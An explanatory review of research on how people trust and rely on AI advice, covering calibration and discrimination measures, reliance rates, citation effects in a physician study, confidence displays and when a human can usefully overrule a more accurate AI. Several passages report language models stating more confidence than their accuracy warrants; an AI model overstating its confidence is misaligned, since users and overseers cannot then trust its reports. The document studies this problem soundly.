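A doctor on a night shift may distrust the hospital's pneumonia classifier but follow it because she has 30 X-rays to read before morning. Her colleague may think the classifier is excellent but not use it, because he has read X-rays on his own for 20 years and forgets to open it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who doesn't trust his adviser but decides that following the advice is still his best option.

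Experiments also find that trust and reliance can differ. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) gave two groups an aid for identifying colours. Its reliability rose from 50% to 100% during the task for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants' dependence on the aid changed with its reliability, but their reported trust did not differ between the groups. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.425 between people's scores on a trust questionnaire and how often they followed the AI. Differences in trust therefore accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed it.

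Trust and reliance can move in opposite directions. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) distrusted AI answers, citing hallucinations and weak mathematics. They still relied on AI more than on the human experts they trusted, partly because of social barriers to asking an expert. Pharmer and colleagues explain that harder tasks may have a similar effect, because the aid makes more visible errors, which lowers trust, while users feel less able to cope alone and may depend on it more. Some users then follow an aid that performs worse than they do, which earlier researchers compared to clinging to a "concrete life preserver".

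### Why more trust is not the goal

Over-reliance means accepting advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Raising trust usually reduces under-reliance and increases over-reliance.

Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a user follows 70% of its advice without being able to tell which advice is right. She accepts 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones. After a training course, she follows 90% of the advice and accepts 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. This is probably an improvement, though she is no better at spotting errors. If the AI were right in only 40 of 100 cases, the same course would lead her to accept 8 more right answers and 12 more wrong ones.

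Schemmer and colleagues suggest two reasons why earlier research focused on getting people to accept advice. Researchers often assumed that the advice was perfect, and some advisers, such as those selling financial products, wanted clients to accept it whether or not it was good. A hospital, however, wants its doctors' trust to match an AI system's reliability, which sometimes means lowering that trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore proposes showing explanations that support the AI's answer only when a user's trust is low.

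A single score for appropriate reliance can rise even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. If an AI is right more often than not, the score rises whenever people follow more of its advice. Someone who accepts all the advice of an AI that is right in 80 of 100 cases scores 80%. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed right advice was not measurably different from their effect on how often people followed wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that people had become better at telling the two apart.

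### Calibration and discrimination

A user's trust in an AI can match its reliability on average without helping the user find errors. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the rate of correct answers. Discrimination is the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, case by case. Both can describe an AI's stated confidence in its answers or a user's confidence in them.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that were correct, and average the gaps:

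ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, confₘ is the average confidence in the bin and accₘ is the share correct. Suppose a user is 90% sure of 50 answers, of which 40 are correct, and 60% sure of another 50, of which 35 are correct. She is overconfident by 10 percentage points in the first bin and underconfident by 10 in the second, so the calibration error is 0.10. These errors cancel out in her average confidence, which equals the overall accuracy of 75%. The measure ignores the direction of the error, as Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

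For discrimination, researchers often use the area under the curve. The curve shows how many correct and incorrect answers lie above each possible confidence threshold, but the area has a simpler meaning. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half:

Area = (pairs where the correct answer gets more confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

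The user above has 75 correct answers and 25 incorrect ones, which make 1,875 pairs. The correct answer gets more confidence in 600 pairs and ties in 925, so the area is 0.57. Random guessing would give 0.5. (The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print leaves out the half for ties, although they also put chance at 0.5.)

The difference between the two measures is clearest when a user trusts every answer equally. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 80 of them correct.

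| User's confidence | Calibration error | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80% in every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| 60% in each correct answer, 50% in each incorrect one | 0.42 | 1 |
| 100% in each correct answer, 0% in each incorrect one | 0 | 1 |

The user who is 80% sure of every answer is perfectly calibrated, but she is equally sure of both answers in all 1,600 pairs, so she cannot tell which answers are wrong. The second user is badly calibrated but could find all 20 errors by checking every answer she is 50% sure of. A hospital manager deciding whether to buy the system needs calibration, while a doctor with time to check 20 answers needs discrimination.

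Confidence ratings with an area below 0.5 can also be useful. In Li and Steyvers (2026), *Learning to Trust*, one simulated AI was more often right when it stated low confidence, so its area was close to 0. Somewhat more than half of the participants who used it learned to interpret its confidence in reverse.

Better calibration and discrimination do not guarantee better decisions. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of explanations to the model's confidence, users improved on both measures, but their answers did not become more accurate. Most users lacked expert knowledge, so they probably didn't know the right answer even if they suspected that the model was wrong.

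### Switching to right advice and resisting wrong advice

Confidence scores also don't show what people do with the advice. Schemmer and colleagues object to simply counting how much right advice people accept, because a doctor who had already diagnosed pneumonia doesn't need to rely on an AI that says the same. They ask people for an answer before and after the advice, and then calculate two rates from the cases where the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right:

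- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which people switched to the AI's answer, out of those where they were wrong at first and the AI was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which people kept their own answer, out of those where they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

Suppose a doctor's first answer is wrong and the AI's is right in 20 cases, and she switches to the AI's answer in 15 of them (75%). In ten other cases her first answer is right and the AI's is wrong, and she keeps her own in four (40%). Following the advice corrects 15 of her answers and makes six wrong, for a net gain of nine correct answers.

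The gain depends on the number of cases of each kind as well as on the rates. With the same rates but ten chances to be corrected and 20 to be misled, she would gain 7.5 correct answers on average and lose 12. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found that 46 physicians were corrected in 64.3% of the 171 cases where the AI could correct them, and kept their right answer in 64.6% of the 48 cases where it could mislead them. Although these rates were almost equal, 110 answers went from wrong to right with the AI's help and only 23 went from right to wrong. By these counts, six of the 23 don't enter either rate, because the physician abandoned a right answer that the AI had also given.

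Neither rate measures discrimination on its own, since a stubborn person will resist most wrong advice without recognising that it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were fake. Participants who received advice without explanations switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and resisted wrong advice 71.9% of the time. They therefore followed wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as right advice, and seem mostly to have kept their first answers whatever the AI advised. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. When the AI highlighted the words behind its judgement, people followed 38.9% of the right advice and about 30.5% of the wrong advice, which is weak evidence of some discrimination. The comparison is imperfect because the rate for right advice covers only reviews that people had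 first got wrong, and the rate for wrong advice covers only those they had first got right.

### When a sensible decision gets a bad score

The net gain of nine answers weights all errors equally. If each of the six answers the advice made wrong did three times as much harm as a corrected answer prevented, the doctor's patients would have been better off without the advice.

The rates also penalise people for errors they could not have detected. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a hypothetical task in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. Someone unsure of the answer should clearly follow the AI, but if she always does, her rate of resisting wrong advice is 0%, the worst possible. Fok and Weld also describe two loan applicants with identical records who receive the same recommendation. If one repays and the other defaults, a measure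 based on outcomes counts following the advice as appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other, although the lender had no way to tell them apart.

Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when a person follows either her own judgement or the AI's advice, whichever is more likely to be right given what she knows. But even perfect reliance does not guarantee good performance. Suppose an image classifier is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let users recognise when it is. Two people accept its right answers and otherwise use their own judgement, which is right 80% of the time for the first and 50% for the second. Both rely on the classifier perfectly, but the first is right in 82% of cases and the second in 55%.

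*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. It then compares the person's average payoff with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer has the higher expected payoff. Researchers can set the payoffs so that a missed blood clot is penalized more than an unnecessary scan.

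In the doctor's case, each right answer in her 30 disagreements with the AI earns one point. She followed the AI 21 times and scored 19. She would have scored 10 by always keeping her own answer and 20 by always following the AI. An ideal decision-maker would score 30 if the available information always showed who was right.

Guo and colleagues divide the 11 lost points into two parts. Someone who followed the AI 21 times but chose the best cases would follow it in all 20 where it was right and one where it was wrong, and would score 29. The doctor therefore lost only one point by following the AI too often, which they call reliance loss. She lost the other ten by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. (They express both as fractions of the gap between the ideal score and the better of the two fixed policies. Here the gap is ten points, so the losses are 0.1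 and 1.)

But if nothing in the cases showed who was right, the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI all 30 times, and a doctor who followed it 21 times would be relying on it too little. The same behaviour can therefore be over-reliance or under-reliance, depending on what the person could have known.

The distinction changed how Guo and colleagues interpreted an earlier experiment with law-school admission questions. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. People followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance much more, so persuading them to trust it less would not have helped much.

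The ideal score is hard to estimate when every case is a different text. In their main estimate, Guo and colleagues treat the observed outcomes as if the ideal decision-maker could have known them, which exaggerates how much better people could have done. They report that a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions. The method also requires researchers to agree on payoffs, and doctors may disagree about how many unnecessary scans are worth one detected clot.

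### Missing beliefs, missing behaviour and missing answers

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Most also used questionnaires, but Raees and Papangelis conclude that reported trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. People also may not do what they say they would, so *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) recommends observing whether they accept, reject or verify advice.

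Records of behaviour are also incomplete. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that chat logs show what users type next but reveal little about their beliefs or later decisions. A user who stops replying may have accepted the chatbot's answer or gone to ask a doctor.

Researchers also disagree about which behaviour to count. In the review, ten studies looked only at whether people's final decisions followed right or wrong advice, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two measured how much the technology swayed decisions for better or worse. If a doctor wrongly diagnoses pneumonia, the AI agrees and she keeps her diagnosis, the first approach counts this as over-reliance, while Schemmer's leaves it out. Two studies of the same doctors could therefore report different amounts of over-reliance.

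Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, and few followed people over time. Reliance may change with experience, particularly when people find out whether the advice was right, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Twenty studies asked people for an answer before showing them the advice. Calculating the two rates requires this initial answer, but many people at work see the advice first. Answering first might make people more careful, though an experiment on predicting re-arrests that Guo and colleagues reanalysed had found no clear difference in accuracy.

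All these measures need a right answer to compare the advice with. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may not have one. If someone asks a chatbot whether to move closer to an ageing parent, researchers can record whether the reply changes the person's mind, but without a right answer they can't judge whether it should have.

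## How users judge reliability from wording, sources and stated confidence

People who ask a chatbot a question usually don't know the right answer, so they have to judge from the reply how far to believe it. The last irony in Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* is that fluent language hides the signs people normally use to judge information: its source, how it was obtained, its age, and any conflict or noise in it.

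A doctor who looks up a drug dose in separate documents may see that one figure comes from a 2009 textbook and that a recent trial of only 30 patients contradicts it. A chatbot may reduce this to "The usual dose is 200 mg twice a day." That sentence may be right, but the doctor can't tell from it that the sources conflict.

Endsley added that nobody knows how reliable such a combined answer is. Some parts may be accurate and others not, and the whole can be less reliable than any of its parts. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%.

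Her argument is weaker against natural language itself, because a sentence can name a source, give a date or express doubt. Many chatbots now add links, and users can ask them how confident they are. But these signs, like explanations, help users judge reliability only if they differ between right and wrong answers and users respond to the difference.

### Wording and length

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people can judge an answer from its wording. They showed answers and explanations from three language models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini) to 122 people in the United States. Each person saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

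The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they measured using the probabilities a language model assigns to each word it might produce next. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

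The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with only 0.59 to 0.60 for participants' estimates and 0.5 for guessing. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that their explanations did not convey. On the multiple-choice questions, participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not significantly better at judging the answers.

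In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. Some replies were a single sentence, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for single sentences.

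Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two possible reasons why models' explanations sound more confident than they should. One is that developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. The other is that a model that has already produced an answer may go on to produce text that fits it.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at telling a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. But no participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. The researchers varied the wording regardless of the model's confidence, then kept only the ratings for which the two happened to match. Someone who used a chatbot with consistently matched wording for a month might learn to take its hedges more seriously, or might stop noticing them.

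These models are old, and the researchers chose questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current models. But newer experiments also find that people judge answers poorly. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people answered questions most accurately after reading medium-length replies from a language model. About 81% of people who read a correct medium-length reply answered correctly. When the reply was wrong, only 25% to 54% of people answered correctly, depending on the reply's length.

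*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, solving a simple physics problem or taking a blood pressure drug. Some saw a wrong answer, such as one that recommended watering the plant every day or one that gave a starting dose five times too high. Right answers averaged 3.78 for accuracy on a five-point scale, and wrong ones averaged 3.63. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, this gap corresponds to an area under the ROC curve of about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Each person rated only one answer, so some of the overlap between ratings of right and wrong answers comes from people using the scale differently.

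### Sources

HFES (2025), the professional society for human factors research, recommends that every AI output identify its sources so that people can judge its reliability. Users seem to want this too. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users, Warren and colleagues found that about 95% checked a chatbot's answers at least sometimes. They most often looked for more information online or reviewed the chatbot's sources, and seldom asked the chatbot how confident it was. But in interviews, one user said she would probably skip the sources if she was in a rush, and another had followed links to websites that didn't exist.

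Chanda and colleagues studied what happens when people do read the sources. They built CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook on skin disease, gives the passages it finds to a language model, and shows the model's answer with the passages it cites. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers, judged whether each cited passage supported them, and could change their answers. The physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

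On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer in the passages, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But the support they saw also greatly affected what they did when CORA was wrong.

| | Physician saw support in at least one citation | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right | Switched to CORA's answer in 93 of 121 cases (76.9%) | Switched in 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
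| Physician right at first, CORA wrong | Kept own answer in 8 of 23 cases (34.8%) | Kept own answer in 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Chanda and colleagues conclude that a citation can make a wrong answer look well founded. This is plausible, and they cite earlier research in which even randomly chosen citations raised people's trust in answers. But the fall in resistance from 92% to 34.8% is based on only 25 and 23 decisions, so its size is very uncertain. The confidence intervals are 79% to 100% for the first figure and 17% to 53% for the second.

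Chanda and colleagues also did not randomly assign how well the passages supported CORA's answers. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have rated the passages more generously. Physicians who were unsure of their first answer might have been more likely both to see support and to switch. Either would link perceived support to switching even if the citations had no effect.

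The low resistance was also more reasonable than it looks. In 144 cases, the physician saw support and either the physician's initial answer or CORA's was right, but not both. CORA was right in 121 of them (84%). The physicians ended up right in 101, so they would have done better by always following CORA. When they saw no support, CORA was right in 50 of 75 such cases and the physicians ended up right in 40. By this count, they lost more right answers through scepticism than through trust, but the count ignores how much harm each error would do.

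The experiment can't show how much the citations contributed to the overall gain, because nobody saw CORA's answers without them. Some physicians may also have corrected themselves simply because they looked at the question again.

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) had people compare pairs of answers that a language model had written from retrieved sources. Participants' trust did not always match the answers' objective quality. A link lets readers check an answer, but it helps little if they trust the answer for having a link and never open it.

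### Age, disagreement and noise

Chanda and colleagues hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that the physicians would judge only whether a passage fitted the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether physicians would have noticed a weak or outdated source, which matters because a passage from an old guideline can fully support an answer that is now wrong.

A chatbot could also warn users when its sources disagree. Some participants in the large experiment by Warren and colleagues read a warning that not all sources agreed on the drug dose. Others saw low confidence as a label, a message in a bubble or a percentage. Signs of low confidence reduced the average accuracy rating only from 3.77 to 3.62, and the effect did not differ significantly between displays. Readers should probably react more strongly when they learn that sources conflict on a drug dose.

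Asking a model the same question several times can reveal some of the noise that a single fluent answer hides. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) defines a model's uncertainty by how likely it is to give conflicting answers. If a doctor asks for a dose three times and gets three different figures, she has good reason to look it up. Three identical figures are weaker evidence that the dose is right, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

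### How much a model's confidence can reveal

An AI could state how confident it is in each answer. A user who relies only on these statements can detect errors no better than the stated confidence separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, however careful she is.

Yona and colleagues reviewed research on factual questions and found that confidence signals usually had an area under the ROC curve of 0.70 to 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and calculated how many correct answers it would have to withhold to cut its error rate to 5%.

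| Area under the curve | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | About 28% |
| 0.95 or more | Under 5% |

In the first row, a model that could give 75 right and 25 wrong answers would give only about 36 right ones and two wrong ones. It would withhold the rest because too many of its right answers have the same confidence as its wrong ones.

Better calibration does not make errors easier to pick out. If answers labelled 90% are right only 70% of the time, a hospital can change the label to 70%, but the answers stay in the same order of confidence.

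The figures in the review come partly from older models working without web search, but *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports a similar result. A language model that judged whether answers were right reached an area of 0.72. Keeping only the answers it accepted raised the share of right answers from 81% to 87%. This filter is useful, but out of every 100 answers it lets through about 11 of the 19 wrong ones and removes about five right ones.

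The confidence a model states in words may be less informative than its internal probabilities. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), answers with higher stated confidence were usually more accurate, but all eight models were overconfident on a test that combined text and images. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by as much as 59.6 points for another model.

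Models also differ greatly in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 leading models 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Two models got better confidence scores than the human tester, but a single tester is a weak standard for what people can do.

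On an unusual task, a model's stated confidence can be useless or misleading. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether models could identify a teenager's writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence had almost no correlation with whether its answers were right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 tended to state higher confidence when they were wrong. The task is too narrow to show how these models behave elsewhere, but a user who has found a model's confidence helpful on medical questions can't assume it will help on other kinds of questions.

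Yona and colleagues suggest that models should express uncertainty instead of withholding answers. A model would add "I'm not sure" to an answer if it would be likely to answer differently when asked again. Its wording would only have to match its internal uncertainty, which should be easier than recognising every error. The 39 right answers withheld in the simulation would then reach the user with a warning.

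If answers with a certain hedge are right 60% of the time, the user still doesn't know which ones are right. The hedge helps her decide what to check, so it is most useful to someone with the time and means to check. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be consistently confident and wrong, and honest hedging gives no warning of those errors.

A doctor can do better than this limit if she has information the model lacks, such as an allergy the patient has just mentioned. The limit is strictest for people with no knowledge of their own, who are also the most likely to need the AI's confidence.

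### Showing confidence to users

A single confidence score can hide that one part of an answer is solid and another is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed uncertainty information helps. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, with answers from GPT-4o mini that were wrong half the time. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on each word that darkened with the model's uncertainty. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

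None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. The group without any display was right 65.7% of the time, and the other groups between 61.7% and 64.8%.

When words were shaded by their probability, people agreed with the AI in 73.0% of cases, compared with 67.4% without shading. Agreement rose by about six percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so the shading increased trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. One possible reason is that a word's probability doesn't measure whether the claim is true. A model may assign a high probability to a false date, and a lower one to "often" only because "usually" would fit just as well.

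Scores for each step reduced people's confidence in their own answers, but also led them to follow links and search the web less often than people without a display. The size of the drop in link use is unclear because the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that a clear diagram of the argument let people assess it without looking elsewhere. If so, the display led people to check the argument against the model's stated uncertainty instead of outside evidence.

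The experiment does not isolate the effect of detail, because the word shading used the model's internal probabilities while the other scores came from asking the model. The researchers also did not select answers with good uncertainty scores, because they wanted to show current methods as they are, including their overconfidence in wrong answers. More informative scores might have helped people more.

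Simpler displays also had little effect. Warren and colleagues compared labels, percentages, message bubbles and source icons with no display. They found only small differences in trust before people learned whether the answer was right, and none afterwards. The earlier result is the better test of the displays, because people no longer need them once they know whether the answer is right.

The displays may also affect trust in later answers. When people learned that an answer was wrong, their trust fell slightly more if the answer had come with a sign of high confidence. The researchers suggest that cautious displays may therefore be safer. But if a chatbot hedges every answer, users can't use the hedging to decide which answers to check.

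People also disagree about what a confidence percentage means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users. Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already verified the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview. Eight people are too few to show how common each reading is, but a patient who takes "85% confident" to mean "already checked" has less reason to look up a dose than one who takes it to mean a 15% chance of error.

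### Learning what an AI's confidence means

Users might learn from experience how often a particular AI is right when it states a given level of confidence, just as a doctor may learn that a colleague who says "certain" is right about four times in five. Li and Steyvers tested whether people can learn this. They showed 200 people brief animations of coloured dots, each with a simulated AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out if it was.

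The colours had equal numbers of dots, so looking harder didn't help. The AI was right half the time, and people could beat chance only by learning how its confidence related to its accuracy. Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the AI.

| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Well matched to accuracy | 62% | 86% |
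| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence within 50 trials. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for. Of the people who saw it, 44% failed to learn, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. Li and Steyvers counted people as failing if they were right in 60% or fewer of the last 20 trials.

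They explain the learning with a simple model. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the person's estimate of the chance that it is right, then:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly she responds to its confidence. With *b* at 0 and *w* at 1, she takes the stated confidence at face value. By the end, people with the overconfident AI had average values of about −1.9 and 2.8. They had learned that the AI was usually wrong when it stated moderate confidence. At those values, a person treats a stated confidence of 80% as an 88% chance that the AI is right, but a stated 60% as only about a 32% chance.

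After each trial, both values change in proportion to the gap between *v* and the result (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong). Everyone in the reversed group at first expected higher confidence to mean higher accuracy. Those who learned the reversal ended with a clearly negative *w*. The rest ended with a *w* close to zero, so they had stopped believing the AI's confidence but had not learned to use it in reverse.

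The experiment shows that people can learn from an AI's confidence under very favourable conditions. The simulated confidence was almost perfectly informative, and someone who had fully learned its pattern would have been right 97% of the time. The internal confidence of the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested had an area under the ROC curve of 0.75. At that level, with scores spread in the same bell-shaped way, a perfect learner would have been right only about 68% of the time.

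Feedback is also much scarcer at work. People in the experiment saw about 25 errors in nine minutes. A doctor who gets one wrong recommendation a day and finds out the truth in only one case in ten would need about 250 working days to learn of 25 errors, and an update may change the AI's confidence before then. When feedback comes late, such as when a patient returns, the doctor may not remember how confident the AI was.

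Li and Steyvers acknowledge these limits and add that their participants could not form their own opinions. A doctor can form her own opinion, which gives her another way to notice the AI's errors. But her opinion may also mislead her about how reliable the AI is. If she assumes she is right, she will count the AI as wrong whenever it correctly disagrees with her.

The cases in which a doctor learns whether an AI was right may also be unrepresentative. Suppose the AI gives 90 of 100 diagnoses with high confidence, and five of those are wrong. It gives the other ten with low confidence, and four of those are wrong. If the doctor orders an extra scan only when confidence is low, she will find those four errors and none of the other five. She will learn, correctly, that low-confidence diagnoses are worth checking, but she may also conclude that high-confidence ones are always right.

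## When a person can correct a more capable AI

A doctor who has learned when to doubt an AI will correct some of its errors, but she will also sometimes overrule it when it is right. As the AI improves, it makes fewer errors for her to correct, and more of the answers she could overrule are right. Once the AI is accurate enough, her patients would do better if she always followed it.

### The break-even point

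Suppose each case has one right answer, and an AI gives that answer in a share *a* of cases. The doctor rejects a share *h* of the wrong advice, and in a share *s* of those cases she then finds the right answer herself. She also rejects a share *f* of the right advice. Each of those rejections is a mistake, because every other answer is wrong. Her accuracy with the advice is:

*a* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*) × *h* × *s*

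The AI's accuracy alone is *a*, so she improves on it only if:

(1 − *a*) × *h* × *s* > *a* × *f*

The left side is the share of cases in which she corrects the AI. The right side is the share in which she replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

A doctor who rejects 75% of wrong advice and then gets 60% of those cases right corrects 45% of the AI's errors, however accurate the AI is. The table shows what share of correct advice she can reject before she does worse than the AI alone.

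| AI's accuracy | AI errors in 100 cases | Errors she corrects | Share of right advice she can reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 9 | 11.25% |
| 90% | 10 | 4.5 | 5% |
| 95% | 5 | 2.25 | 2.4% |
| 99% | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45% |

The doctor who got 94.5 cases right with a 90% accurate AI, in the earlier example, also corrected 45% of its errors. She beat the AI because she never rejected its correct advice. If she had rejected more than 5% of that advice, she would have done worse than the AI.

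The condition also limits how many of the AI answers she overrules can be right. If she corrects 60% of the wrong answers she overrules, then at least 62.5% of all the answers she overrules must be wrong. In general, this minimum is 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the share of the overruled wrong answers that she corrects. With only two possible answers, *s* is 1 and the minimum is half. The minimum does not depend on the AI's accuracy, but it is harder to meet when the AI is seldom wrong.

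To meet it, the doctor must be good at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose her levels of doubt about right and wrong recommendations follow two bell curves of equal width. To catch 75% of the errors and just break even, she needs an area under the ROC curve of about 0.91 with the 80% accurate AI and 0.97 with the 95% accurate one. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who judged language models' answers from their wording reached about 0.6. A doctor has medical knowledge and the patient in front of her, so she should do better, but 0.97 is a very high standard.

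If she overrules the AI only when she is very sure, she will reject less of its correct advice but also catch fewer of its errors. If she never overrules it, she scores exactly *a*.

### Attention, and knowing when it has lapsed

A doctor catches fewer errors when she pays less attention. Suppose she spots 90% of an AI's wrong recommendations when she reads carefully and 30% when she skims. If she reads three-quarters of all recommendations carefully, she catches 75% of the errors. If months of good advice lead her to read only a quarter of them carefully, she catches 45%.

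A doctor who knew when she was skimming could limit the damage by going back to those cases or asking a colleague. Endsley's third irony is that more capable AI makes people worse at compensating in this way. She bases it partly on the very weak correlation between people's situation awareness and their own estimate of it. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* gives several reasons for this mismatch. For example, people don't know what information they have missed, and poor awareness leads to a bad outcome only some of the time, so they learn little from their lapses. A capable AI probably makes learning from lapses even harder, because if a doctor skims 100 recommendations and 95 of them are right, 95 of her lapses have no consequences.

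The survey of Tesla drivers fits this account only partly. Besides the drivers who reported complacency, 21% said they relied on Autopilot too much and 15% reported mind-wandering and fatigued driving. Some drivers therefore knew that their attention lapsed. But drivers who know this in general can still fail to notice a lapse at the moment they need to take over.

Endsley gives two reasons to expect AI to make the problem worse than older automation did. AI works in more situations, so people spend longer without taking part in the task, and its opacity makes it harder for them to judge how well they understand it. Both reasons are plausible, but they rest on research on other automation, not on measurements of people using AI.

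Inattention also prevents a doctor from rejecting correct advice, an effect that Endsley doesn't discuss. If she approves everything without reading it, her accuracy falls to the AI's and no lower. She can do worse than the AI only if she overrides it without being able to tell when she should. An inattentive supervisor is therefore mostly useless rather than harmful, as long as the AI keeps working as well as it did in testing. She becomes dangerous if its performance suddenly drops while the hospital is relying on her to notice.

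### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Wickens's lumberjack effect concerns those moments. The name comes from the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall, applied here to the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task a system takes over. A program that highlights a suspicious spot on an X-ray has a lower degree of automation than one that also names the disease and chooses the treatment.

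The main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 studies, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. With a higher degree of automation, people performed better and had less work while the system functioned. When it failed, they performed worse, and they had less situation awareness. Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces.

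Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, put licensed nuclear power crews in a full-scale control room simulator, where they used a computerised system to carry out operating procedures, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, although it had been predicted to fall. More automation did not reduce workload or make the crews worse at handling failures. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex ones.

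Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. Their most important objection was that the fault was in the plant, where a valve stuck open, while the system that helped the crews kept working. Similarly, a hospital would learn little about how doctors cope with a faulty diagnostic AI if it gave them one that worked and a patient who suddenly got worse. More automation might well help in that situation, because it leaves the doctor more time for the patient.

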